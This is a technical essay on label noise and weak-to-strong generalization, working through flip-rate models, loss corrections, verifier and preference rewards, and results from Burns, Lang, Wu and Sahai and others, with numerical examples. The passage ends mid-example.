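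In a finite sample, a single badly estimated case can set the minimum or maximum, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1% and 99% quantiles instead, ideally on fresh cases. The student must also be able to represent η̃. A linear logistic model can output probabilities close to 1 whatever the flip rates are, and a network that has memorised its labels will give estimates of zero for both rates. In Menon and colleagues' tests with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the ordinary error on Spambase was 10.8% with estimated rates and 10.3% with the true rates. On the digits, it was 4.1% with either.

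With more classes, Patrini and colleagues take the input most likely to be labelled k as the anchor for class k and use its predicted label probabilities as a row of T. Zhang and colleagues show that this anchor can come from the wrong class. The method works if inputs from class k are more likely to be labelled k than inputs from any other class. On the digits at 60%, true 2s were labelled "7" more often than true 7s were, which probably explains why forward correction's accuracy was 97.3% with the true matrix but only 64.9% with the estimated one.

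*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes both class-conditional flips and this dominance condition. With two classes, dominance only means that ρ+ + ρ− is below 1, so this problem does not arise.

### What a few clean labels buy

A small set of verified cases removes the need for the anchor assumption. Checking the supervisor's labels on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers would give estimates of ρ+ and ρ− with standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.03. These estimates determine the decision threshold to within about 0.03, so 200 checks are enough for most purposes. The checks also make it possible to compare flip rates within a class, for example between long and short correct answers, which is impossible with noisy data alone.

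Clothing1M shows how the two compare on real label noise. It has a million clothing images with noisy labels in 14 classes, and another 50,000 training images with clean labels. Patrini and colleagues estimated T from images that had both noisy and clean labels.

| Training of the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million noisy labels, no correction | 68.9% |
| 1 million noisy labels, backward | 69.1% |
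| 1 million noisy labels, forward | 69.8% |
| 50,000 clean labels | 75.2% |
| Forward on the noisy labels, then 50,000 clean | 80.4% |

Correction added less than one percentage point, and training only on clean labels did better with a twentieth as many labels. The last row shows that the noisy labels still helped. It is unclear how much of that benefit depended on correction, because Patrini and colleagues didn't fine-tune the uncorrected network for comparison. A small gain would be expected if the real errors varied with the image, but other explanations would fit too.

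### A test for unequal flip rates

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical test of whether the flip rates ρ+ and ρ− are equal, and uses "class-conditional" only for unequal rates. The test assumes that neither rate depends on the input, so it does not check the independence condition.

The test needs a different kind of anchor, cases so ambiguous that an expert would put their true posterior at 1/2. Unequal flip rates move the noisy posterior of such a case away from 1/2, to 0.4 in the running example, while equal rates leave it there. The user fits a logistic regression to the noisy labels and tests whether its prediction at the anchors differs significantly from 1/2. With a standard error of 0.05, a prediction of 0.4 would be two standard errors away, and more anchors make the test more powerful. Poyiadzi and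 colleagues also assume that a logistic model describes the true posterior.

Passing this test is not evidence of independence. A supervisor could mislabel 5% of short answers and 45% of long ones, with the same rates for correct and incorrect answers. Every truly ambiguous answer would still have a noisy posterior of 1/2, so the test would not detect that the flip rate depends on length.

### Preferences and imperfect verifiers

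Two kinds of language-model training use these corrections quite differently. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the student generates answers and receives a reward of 1 for each one the verifier accepts. If the verifier has the same error rates as the supervisor in the running example, the unbiased reward is (reward − 0.1)/0.6, which is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

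However, this correction often changes nothing. Group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts three of eight answers, each accepted answer gets 1.29 and each rejected one −0.77, with or without the correction, because the subtraction cancels the correction's shift and the division cancels its scaling. A method that only subtracts the average would take steps 0.6 times as large without the correction as with it, in the same expected direction. Class-conditional verifier errors therefore mostly increase the number of samples training needs, and correction can't undo that increase.

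Correcting the loss can help more in preference training. A reward model scores each response and commonly models the probability that people prefer one response to another as the logistic function of the difference in scores. The order in which the two responses appear is arbitrary, so errors that don't depend on the order flip both "classes" at the same rate, and the threshold stays at 1/2. These errors cause problems when the student combines comparisons.

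Suppose four responses J, K, L and M have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and people compare J with M, K with L, and L with M. If 10% of the choices flip, a model that ignores the flips fits a difference of 2.05 between J and M instead of 4, and 1.12 for each of the other two pairs instead of 1.5. With M at 0, this puts J at 2.05 and K at 2.24. The model ranks the two best responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data, because the flips shrink the one large difference more than the two small ones. Forward correction with the right flip rate restores J to 4 and K to 3.

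This doesn't contradict the ranking result, which concerns the inputs that carry the labels. Here those inputs are pairs, and the noisy probabilities of the three pairs are still in the true order. But the ranking that matters is of single responses. It matters for training too, because the 2025 guarantee for symmetric losses on noisy preferences requires a reward that ranks responses correctly.

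### When the assumed rates are wrong

Every correction with fixed rates treats two cases alike if they have the same noisy posterior. The supervisor described earlier rejects 5% of short correct answers and 55% of long ones, for an average ρ+ of 0.3, and accepts 10% of wrong answers of any length. A long answer that is certainly correct has a noisy posterior of 0.45, while a short one with a 60% chance of being correct has 0.61. Correcting with the average rates changes these to 0.58 and 0.85. The long answer is still wrongly ranked below the short one, and the corrected numbers could be mistaken for true probabilities.

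Short answers that are certain to be correct get a value of 1.42. Values above 1 are impossible, so a reader can at least see that something is wrong. Forward correction, or clipping the value to 1, would hide even that sign.

The same mistake can grow during reinforcement learning. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers on average but 90% of one particular kind, and the correction assumes a 30% rejection rate for correct answers, the corrected reward for that kind of wrong answer averages 1.33. The average for correct answers is 1 if the verifier does reject 30% of them, and 0.88 if it rejects 37%. The student will produce more of the wrong answers that earn the higher reward, which will raise the verifier's overall error rate, so the rates measured before training will no longer be accurate.

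## What changes when the flips depend on the input?

When the flip rates vary with the input, each input has its own line linking the true posterior to the noisy one:

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+(x) − ρ−(x)) · η(x) + ρ−(x)

A noise-blind student with enough data and capacity still learns η̃, but sorting inputs by η̃ may no longer give the true ranking.

Suppose a supervisor misjudges 40% of answers to hard questions and 10% of answers to easy ones, whether the answers are correct or wrong. An answer to a hard question has a 0.9 chance of being correct, and an answer to an easy question has a 0.7 chance. Their noisy posteriors are

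hard question: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

easy question: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The student ranks the better answer below the worse one, and more data only makes it surer of that order. It still accepts both answers, which is the right decision. In general, if both classes flip at the same rate f(x) at a given input, then

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − 1/2)

and the two sides have the same sign whenever f(x) is below one half. Menon and colleagues conclude that the best decisions under ordinary error don't change. Only answers on the same side of 1/2 can swap places. Class-conditional flips with unequal rates do the opposite, since they preserve the ranking but move the decisions.

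If the flip rates differ both between inputs and between classes, the student can get both the ranking and the decisions wrong. Suppose the supervisor is too strict with long answers (ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.1) and too lenient with short ones (ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.3). A long answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct gets a noisy posterior of 0.46, and a short one with a 0.4 chance gets 0.54. The student therefore ranks the two answers in the wrong order and misclassifies both at a threshold of 0.5, even though the flip rates sum to 0.4 everywhere, as in the running example. No single threshold fixes this, because long answers need a cut at 0.4 and short ones need a cut at 0.6.

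The guarantee for balanced error fails when the flip rate depends on the input, even if both classes flip at the same rate. If the right cut on η is t, the right cut on η̃ is t + f(x)(1 − 2t), which varies with the input unless t is 1/2. With 60% of answers correct, the cut for balanced error is 0.52 on the hard questions and 0.58 on the easy ones. Counting positive labels doesn't give either value.

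A symmetric loss also stops protecting a student with limited capacity. Menon and colleagues show that, when both classes flip at the same rate f(x), each input's contribution to the loss is multiplied by 1 − 2f(x), which gives hard questions a weight of 0.2 and easy ones 0.8. A flexible student can ignore these weights because it fits every input separately, but a limited student will do worse on hard questions in order to do better on easy ones. Menon and colleagues cite a bound from Ghosh and colleagues (2015), which says that the student's error is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times the lowest error its capacity allows, where f is the highest flip rate. If that rate is 40%, an error of 2% could grow to 10%. The bound applies to a student that minimises the number of disagreements with its labels or another symmetric loss.

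### When most labels in a region are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are informative at every input. Suppose instead that 10% of the questions involve a popular misconception that the supervisor shares. It mislabels 70% of the answers to these questions and 10% of all other answers, so its overall accuracy is 84%. Suppose also that the text always determines whether an answer is correct.

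A flexible student with unlimited data gets every misconception question wrong and every other question right. Its accuracy is 90%, and the performance gap recovered is 6/16, or 0.375. But it does worse than its supervisor on the misconception questions, because the supervisor gets 30% of them right. If the flips had been class-conditional, with the same average rate of 16% in each class, the student would have made no errors.

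Testing on the supervisor's labels can't reveal the problem, because this student matches 88% of held-out labels, while a student that was always correct would match only 84%. AUC on true labels hardly reveals it either. The noisy posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1 for correct and wrong answers to ordinary questions, and 0.3 and 0.7 for correct and wrong answers to misconception questions. The student therefore ranks a wrong answer above a correct one only when both are answers to misconception questions. If half of the answers to each kind of question are correct, this happens in 1% of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the student's AUC is 0.99.

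A weak model that always gives the same text the same label is an extreme case, because its flip rate is 0 or 1 at every input.

### Noise that grows towards the boundary

Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives input-dependent flips under three conditions, as long as the two rates sum to less than 1 at every input:

- The flip rates depend on the input only through a score that puts inputs in their true order.
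- Both rates are highest where η is near 1/2, and neither rises as η moves away from 1/2 in either direction.
- The difference ρ+ − ρ− never rises as the score rises.

This is called boundary-consistent noise. When both classes have the same flip rate f(x) at each input, the earlier formula gives the distance of η̃ from 1/2 as the distance of η from 1/2 multiplied by 1 − 2f(x). If the flip rate falls with distance from the boundary, both factors grow together, so the order can't change. For example, if we swap the rates in the opening example, 10% flips move the answer at 0.9 to 0.82 and 40% flips move the answer at 0.7 to 0.54, which preserves their order.

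The condition on the difference matters only when the rates are unequal. For example, a supervisor might never reject a correct answer, but accept 30% of wrong answers where the true posterior η is at most 1/2 and none where it is higher. An answer with η = 0.5 would then get a noisy posterior of 0.65, while one with η = 0.6 would stay at 0.6, which reverses their order.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ranking inputs by η̃ also gives the same order as ranking them by η if, as η rises, ρ+ never rises and ρ− never falls. Such a supervisor is less likely to reject a correct answer if it looks plausible, and more likely to accept a wrong answer if it looks plausible. Both tendencies make η̃ rise with η.

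For boundary-consistent noise, Menon and colleagues also bound how far a student's AUC can fall short of the best possible. The shortfall comes from pairs of inputs that the student puts in the wrong order, and each such pair costs an amount proportional to the gap between the two posteriors. Noise shrinks those gaps, but never by more than a factor of 1 − m, where m is the largest value of ρ+(x) + ρ−(x). A mistake that is expensive on true labels must therefore cost something on noisy labels too:

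shortfall on true labels ≤ [π̃(1 − π̃) / π(1 − π)] · shortfall on noisy labels / (1 − m)

The factor in square brackets adjusts for the different shares of positives among true and noisy labels. If both shares are one half and the worst flip rate is 40% in each class, a student within 0.01 of the best AUC on noisy labels is within 0.05 of the best AUC on true labels. When the flips are class-conditional, the two sides are equal.

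Menon and colleagues tested this kind of noise on handwritten digits, flipping labels more often for digits nearer the boundary. They used the Isotron, an algorithm that alternates between adjusting a linear score and fitting a non-decreasing curve from the score to the label probability, so it can be run without knowing the flip rates. With 45% of labels flipped, the Isotron separated 6s from 7s with 80.9% accuracy on clean labels, against 68.7% for ordinary linear regression. With 16% flipped, both reached about 98.7%. The researchers had first removed the digits that a linear rule couldn't separate with a clear margin, so the conditions were favourable.

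They consider boundary-consistent noise a reasonable model of human annotation, because people make more mistakes on harder cases. But the theorem requires that the cases the supervisor finds hard are the ones that remain uncertain given everything the student sees. A long proof may settle a question for a strong student, so that η is close to 1, and still be the hardest text for a weak supervisor to check. The answer at 0.9 in the opening example could have the higher flip rate for this reason.

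| Flip rates | True ranking | Decisions at η = 1/2 | Balanced error, cutting η̃ at the share of positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each class | survives | survive if the two rates are equal | survives |
| Equal for both classes at each input, below one half | can fail | survive | can fail |
| Boundary-consistent | survives | survive if the two rates are equal at each input | can fail |
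| Any rates summing to less than 1 at each input | can fail | can fail | can fail |

### Two truths behind the same labels

A cleverer method might be expected to undo the damage. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without further assumptions none can, using an example with three inputs. Input a is always positive and input c is always negative. Input b is uncertain, and the example has two possible worlds that differ only there. Here they are with ρ, the largest allowed sum of the flip rates, set to 0.4:

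| | True posterior at b | Flips at b | Noisy posterior at b | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict supervisor | 0.625 | rejects 20% of correct answers | 0.5 | accept |
| Lenient supervisor | 0.375 | accepts 20% of wrong answers | 0.5 | reject |

The flip rates at a and c are the same in both worlds, so the noisy data are identical however many examples the student collects. Any decision the student makes about b is wrong in one of the worlds, where its error on b is 62.5% instead of 37.5%.

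Inputs a and c are anchor points, where the true label is certain. The student can still measure the flip rates, but only at these two inputs. If the noise were class-conditional, the same rates would apply at b, and the student could use them to calculate the true posterior there.

Im and Grigas use this example to prove that, for any method and any sample size, there is a problem on which the method's expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least ρ/16, or 2.5 percentage points at ρ = 0.4. They also prove that ordinary training on noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes with more data, if the student minimises the number of disagreements with those labels. They call ordinary training optimal, but only in the sense that both bounds are proportional to ρ. The constants differ by a factor of 48, and at ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is 120%, which is uninformative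 because error can't exceed 100%.

### What "nearly optimal" means

*Label Noise* gets much closer bounds from relative signal strength, its measure of how much of the student's margin survives the noise at each input. With two classes, this is

(η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2), or zero if this is negative

When the flip rates are equal and below one half, it is 1 − 2f(x), which gives 0.2 for the answer at 0.9 in the opening example and 0.8 for the one at 0.7. It is zero on the misconception questions because the most common label is wrong.

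Consider all problems in which the signal strength exceeds some level κ on all but a share ε of inputs. For two classes and n examples, *Label Noise* proves two bounds on excess error, up to constants and logarithms in the sampling terms:

- On its worst problem in this set, every method has an expected excess of at least about ε/2 + 1/(κ√n).
- A noise-blind student has an expected excess of at most about ε + √V/(κ√n) on any of them, where V measures the student's flexibility.

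The upper bound assumes that the student minimises the number of disagreements with the noisy labels and can represent the best decision rule for those labels. More data shrinks the sampling term but not the ε term. If κ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, keeping the sampling term the same size takes 16 times as much data. In the misconception example, ε is 0.1 and the noise-blind student has an excess error of 10 percentage points.

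These are minimax results, which judge each method by the problem on which it does worst, so they don't imply that the noise-blind student learns the true labels. The misconception example shows why no method can do much better. If we reverse the true labels on the misconception questions but keep the recorded labels, the supervisor is right on 70% of those questions and a noise-blind student gets them all right. A method that overruled the majority label would gain ten points in the original example and lose ten in this one, and no method can distinguish the two because the recorded labels are the same. The remaining factor of two arises because a method that identified where the labels were unreliable could guess at random there, while the noise-blind student may be wrong every time.

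The result also applies only to someone who knows nothing about how the flips arise. In the running example, moving the threshold improved on the noise-blind student, but finding the right threshold required knowing the flip rates. A few clean labels on the misconception questions would help in the same way.

*Label Noise* also derives the conditions under which ε is zero for any number of classes. If the true label is certain at every input, it only has to be the most common label there after flipping. With ten classes, this can hold even when almost 90% of labels are wrong. If the true label may be uncertain in any way, the errors at each input must be spread evenly over the wrong classes, though the error rate can vary from input to input.

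### How real annotators make mistakes

Researchers can compare real errors with these models only if they have both the noisy and the true label for each case. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image, producing the dataset CIFAR-10N. The researchers also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to create CIFAR-100N.

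Single workers mislabelled about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images. Taking the majority of each image's three labels cut this to 9.0%, and choosing a wrong label whenever any worker gave one raised it to 40.2%. Workers mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles, and made other errors at a low and fairly even rate. A class-conditional matrix can describe this pattern, but it can't show whether some trucks are easier to mistake than others.

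A rough check of the published error rates suggests that workers tended to make mistakes on the same images. If each worker independently had a 17.7% chance of mislabeling any image, about 44% of images would have at least one wrong label, and the majority would be wrong on at most 8.3%. The actual figures are 40.2% and 9.0%. This could partly be because some classes are harder than others, which class-conditional noise allows. In a direct test, Wei and colleagues compared label flips across images with different features and concluded that the errors depend on the image as well as its class. They also found that training methods perform differently on human errors than on synthetic class-conditional ones.

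On CIFAR-100N, workers mislabelled 40.2% of images. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A student trained without accounting for label noise would probably misclassify many of these images even if the errors depended only on the class.

*Label Noise* used these datasets to test how well a student does when trained without correcting for the noise. The student was a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The table compares its percentage accuracy on clean test labels with that of the best of four methods designed for noisy labels.

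| Training labels | Wrong labels | Noise-blind student | Best of four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 9.0 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17.2 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three | 40.2 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2 | 83.2 | 73.8 |

Much of the advantage may come from DINOv2. In the same paper, accuracy depended heavily on feature quality, and a network trained from scratch on noisy labels got worse as the noise increased. The CIFAR-10N rows give a more informative comparison. There, the student lost only three points when the share of wrong labels rose from 9% to 40%. *Label Noise* estimated the signal strength by training one classifier on clean labels and another on the worst-of-three labels. It conjectures that the signal is zero for at most 4% of images, which fits the small loss. Human errors can therefore depend on the input without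 changing most decisions, at least for everyday pictures whose true class is rarely in doubt.

The simpler noise model may be good enough for some purposes. *LARP* (2025), a study of filtering out bad training data before choosing a model, repeated its experiments on the first workers' labels from CIFAR-10N and got results similar to those with uniformly random flips.

Newer datasets cover tasks closer to those of language models. *Adjudicator* (2025) describes AlleNoise, a collection of more than 500,000 product titles in which about 15% of the category labels are wrong in ways that depend on the product. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and reports an annotation error rate of over 50%. The paper attributes such errors to ambiguous wording and to queries that depend on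 what the database contains. Both causes vary from question to question, so the errors are unlikely to be class-conditional. A student's ranking depends on whether the mistakes are concentrated on particular kinds of question, which an overall error rate doesn't show.

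## Does a weak model's error look like noise to a stronger student?

If the student reads the same input as the weak model, the weak model's errors cannot be class-conditional unless the weak model is perfect or its labels are useless. Strong students often outperform weak supervisors anyway, because they fail to learn some of the supervisor's errors. How much a student gains therefore depends on how easily it can represent and learn those errors.

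### A short proof

Suppose the supervisor is a trained model that always gives the same text the same label, so that Ỹ is a function of X. Class-conditional noise requires every correct answer to have the same probability ρ+ of receiving a negative label. For any particular correct answer, this supervisor's probability of giving a negative label is either 0 or 1, so ρ+ must be 0 or 1. The same argument applies to wrong answers and ρ−.

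If both rates are 0, the supervisor is perfect. If one is 0 and the other is 1, it gives every answer the same label, and if both are 1, it reverses every label. The rates sum to less than 1 only when the supervisor is perfect. If the text doesn't determine whether an answer is correct, no function of the text can be perfect, so the rates can't sum to less than 1.

A weak model that samples its labels can have a flip rate between 0 and 1 on a given text. The rate will still vary from text to text, because the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer for some texts and splits it more evenly for others.

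With a deterministic supervisor, the noisy posterior is 0 or 1 at every input, and a flexible student with unlimited data learns to reproduce the labels. In the running example, the student would be 78% accurate on new answers, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. More data and capacity bring the student closer to its supervisor here, rather than closer to the truth as they do under class-conditional noise. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, points out that a student can outperform its supervisor only if it isn't too good at predicting the supervisor's labels.

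Real students do outperform their supervisors. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, and PGR was above zero on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI calculated PGR from AUC, so a shift in the decision threshold can't explain the gains.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to noise models for the same reason used in the proof. When a weaker model or a simple rule supplies the labels, some inputs always get the wrong label, and no outside process corrupts the labels. They conclude that class-conditional noise is the wrong model. They also doubt that "instance-dependent noise" suitably describes these errors, since the flip rate at each input can only be 0 or 1.

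A deterministic error can behave like noise for a particular student, even though it isn't noise by definition. For example, a supervisor could compute a scrambled number from each text, as a cryptographic hash function does, and mislabel the answer if the number falls in a certain range. Its labels would be a function of the text, but no practical student could predict its errors on new answers.

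The earlier results about counting disagreements need only a weaker condition, which is that within each true class, the flips are unrelated to the decisions of any student that training could produce. For example, suppose a student accepts a fraction a of the correct answers, and the supervisor rejects 30% of those and 30% of the rest. The student then disagrees with the labels on a fraction 0.3a + 0.7(1 − a) of correct answers, exactly as it would if the flips were random. A weak model's errors can meet the condition for one student and violate it for another.

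### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They extracted a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained weak supervisors on the first k features, using 10,000 true labels. The supervisors then labelled another 13,000 questions for students that used more features. Each student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

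The students barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with the weak labels much more often than those labels were right. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with the labels only when they were right, so these students had learned the supervisors' errors.

The researchers then replaced the weak labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the weak supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The students were about as accurate as the original supervisor, so the students had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

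A second experiment used full language models and six sets of labels with the same error rate. Each set had its errors in different places:

- wherever the weak model made them
- on randomly chosen examples
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples about which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on the examples that this strong model got right with the most confidence

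PGR varied greatly between the six sets, although supervisor accuracy gave no reason to expect a difference. When the errors came from a weak model, students often improved at first and then began to copy them. They began copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts. This makes sense because the flip rate in that set is 1 above a certain length and 0 below it, so length alone predicts every error. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

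The random flips show what students can do under favourable conditions, but they are a poor guide to human supervision. Burns and colleagues warn that it is very easy to choose errors that students generalise well from, and that such errors are very unlike the human errors that matter.

Their most extreme test added a sentence to the prompt after each example, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", with the weak model's label filled in. They trained some students with an ordinary loss and others with a confidence loss, which also rewards a student for agreeing with its own current prediction and so makes it easier for the student to disagree with the supervisor.

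| Training | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still produced gains on several tasks, but the average gain almost disappeared. The independence condition can't explain this difference, because it fails with or without the added sentence: the input determines the label in both versions. The sentence only makes the label easy to read off. Without it, the student would have to work out how the weak model labels answers.

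### When similar answers have better labels

Lang and colleagues replace independence with a condition on how the errors are arranged. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same answer. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same label. If a mislabelled answer has correctly labelled neighbours, a student that is robust there can't copy the wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong.

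Suppose the running example's 600 correct answers are 120 distinct answers, each phrased five ways. The supervisor rejects one phrasing of 105 answers and all five phrasings of the other 15, which makes 105 + 75 = 180 mistakes, or 30%. A robust student has to accept or reject all five phrasings together. For each of the 105 answers, accepting contradicts one label and rejecting contradicts four, so a student that minimises disagreement with the labels accepts. It rejects the other 15 answers because all five labels for each are rejections. Its error on correct answers is therefore 75/600, or 12.5%.

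If the supervisor always rejected the longest of the five phrasings, its errors would be completely predictable, but the student would still correct them as long as it treated all five alike.

The general bound follows from a short calculation. For one true class, let

- α be the share of cases with wrong labels (0.3 here)
- g be the share of correctly labelled cases that the student gets right
- b be the share of mislabelled cases that the student gets right
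- w be the share of all cases on which the student disagrees with the labels

The student disagrees with the labels when it gets a correctly labelled case wrong or a mislabelled case right:

w = (1 − α)(1 − g) + αb

Its true error is the same, except that it gets the mislabelled case wrong:

true error = (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − b) = w + α(1 − 2b)

So the student benefits from disagreeing with its labels if it gets more than half of the mislabelled cases right. Nothing so far guarantees that it does, so the argument needs another property of the labels, called expansion. The labels have expansion c if, for any large enough set of correctly labelled cases that the student could get right, the set's neighbours include a share of the mislabelled cases at least c times the set's share of the correctly labelled cases. In the example, the four good phrasings of one answer are 1/105 of the correctly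 labelled cases, and their one mislabelled neighbour is 1/180 of the mislabelled cases, so c is 105/180, or about 0.58.

A robust student that gets a case right also gets its neighbours right, so b is at least cg. Lang and colleagues assume that the student fits the labels well enough for g to be at least 3/4. This gives

true error ≤ w + α(1 − 3c/2)

The student in the example disagrees with 105/600 = 17.5% of the labels, so the bound is 0.175 + 0.3 × 0.125, or about 21%. This is well above the actual 12.5% but below the supervisor's 30%.

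If the student isn't robust everywhere, the bound rises by 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of cases where it isn't robust. At α = 0.3 that factor is 1.5, so with the same disagreement rate, a lack of robustness on 6% of cases would eliminate the guaranteed gain. A second version of the theorem lets a student treat a few neighbours differently, but requires a stricter form of expansion. Another result covers inputs that the supervisor doesn't label, and includes the classic analysis of co-training, where two learners use separate views of each case.

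The bound also requires a student that can't easily label neighbouring examples differently. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. Their supervisor calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it contains "horrible" more often, and abstains if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by giving weight to those two words. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. The table covers reviews that the supervisor labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five runs.

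| True class | Expansion c | Wrong labels | Student disagrees with labels | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted that the student would improve on negative reviews, and it guaranteed no improvement on positive ones. The student did slightly worse on positive reviews, so its average error over the two classes fell only from 22% to 19.5%. Some of the gain on negative reviews may just be a threshold shift, since a supervisor that labels too many positive reviews as negative tends to produce a student that does the same.

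Checking expansion requires true labels to identify the supervisor's errors. Lang and colleagues also used language models to find paraphrases and could only approximate the worst case, so their figures are evidence that expansion can hold in real data but don't guarantee it.

### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

Expansion does not explain why a wrongly labelled case should have well-labelled neighbours. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) suggest that many examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use to find the true label, and a hard pattern, which only the strong student can use. The weak model labels these overlapping examples well, so the student can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to examples where the easy pattern is missing.

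Suppose 50% of answers contain both patterns, 30% only the easy one and 20% only the hard one. The weak model is 90% accurate on answers with the easy pattern and 50% accurate on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 82%. If the student matches it on the first two groups and gets the last group entirely right, the student's accuracy is 92%.

The student can learn the hard pattern only from the overlapping examples, so the useful sample size is half the number of labels. In a synthetic experiment with few overlapping examples, the student struggled to learn the hard pattern and could do worse on easy examples. As the researchers added more overlapping examples, the student's accuracy rose towards that of a student trained on true labels.

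Shin and colleagues rely on Natarajan and colleagues for the claim that a student can learn the hard pattern from noisy labels. The claim would follow if, among overlapping examples of the same true class, the weak model's errors were unrelated to the hard pattern. This requirement is much weaker than independence from the whole input, and it is more believable because the weak model can't use the hard pattern.

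The examples with only the hard pattern are more of a problem. In the simplified model, their easy features are all zero and the weak model does not use the rest, so it gives them all the same label. A flexible student could easily learn the rule "if the easy pattern is missing, reject", and it improves only if it learns the general hard pattern instead of this special-case rule. To handle this, the theorem assumes expansion from the overlapping examples to the hard ones and a robust student, so it depends on the conditions of Lang and colleagues.

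### A student that could copy its supervisor exactly

In the experiment with nested features, students that could represent their supervisor gained very little. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student able to represent its weak supervisor exactly can still approach 100% accuracy from labels that are barely better than guesses. They exclude independent label noise, which they regard as a more trivial case.

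Both models are linear classifiers with more features than training examples. Each fits its training labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. The true label is the sign of one feature. In the student's representation, this feature belongs to a small group that varies much more than the rest, while in the weak model's representation the gap in variation is smaller. This difference stands in for the student's better pretraining.

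On a new case, the student's score behaves like λ times the true feature plus independent noise of standard size, which gives an accuracy of

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

Accuracy is 53% at λ = 0.1, 75% at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 10. Each weak label contains a faint trace of the true feature, and over many examples these traces add up because they all point the same way. Keeping the weights small favours features that vary a lot, so the student puts the accumulated signal mainly on the true feature. It fits the rest of each label with tiny weights on a huge number of other features, whose effects largely cancel on new cases.

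With too few weak labels, the student does no better than guessing. Above a threshold, its accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows. In one setting that Wu and Sahai plot, a weak model trained on n true labels has to label about n^1.1 new examples to pass that threshold, or roughly 2,000 for n = 1,000, ignoring constants. The theory describes very large problems with normally distributed features, and in simulations with n = 50 the improvement was gradual.

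This seems to contradict the nested-feature experiment, but the two may differ in the number of labels per feature. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels far outnumber the features. Burns and colleagues used 13,000 weak labels, and a language model's internal state typically has a few thousand features, so their students were probably closer to that situation. If so, a student copies an error only if it can represent the error and has enough labels for the error to stand out.

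### The part of the error that a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* makes the idea of a student-relative error exact for a simple class of students. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a supervisor that outputs a number and a student that fits it by least squares, using a fixed set of features. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they can't. Let A be the error the student would make even with true labels. In mean squared error,

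supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

The student therefore does better than its supervisor if the error it filters out is larger than A. Suppose two supervisors both have an error of 5 and A is 0.5. If the student inherits 4 from the first supervisor and filters out the rest, its error is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, whereas if it inherits 1 from the second, its error is 1.5. Someone choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer either supervisor, and could easily choose a slightly more accurate one whose errors the student inherits in full.

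Under class-conditional noise, no function of the input can represent the random part of the labels. The noise therefore only shrinks and shifts a flexible student's predictions, as derived earlier, without changing their ranking. A weak model's errors can contain other patterns that change the ranking.

Unfortunately, the weak labels don't reveal how an error splits. Li and Cai show this with three independent features u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v, and the supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The truth may be u/2 + v or exactly the opposite:

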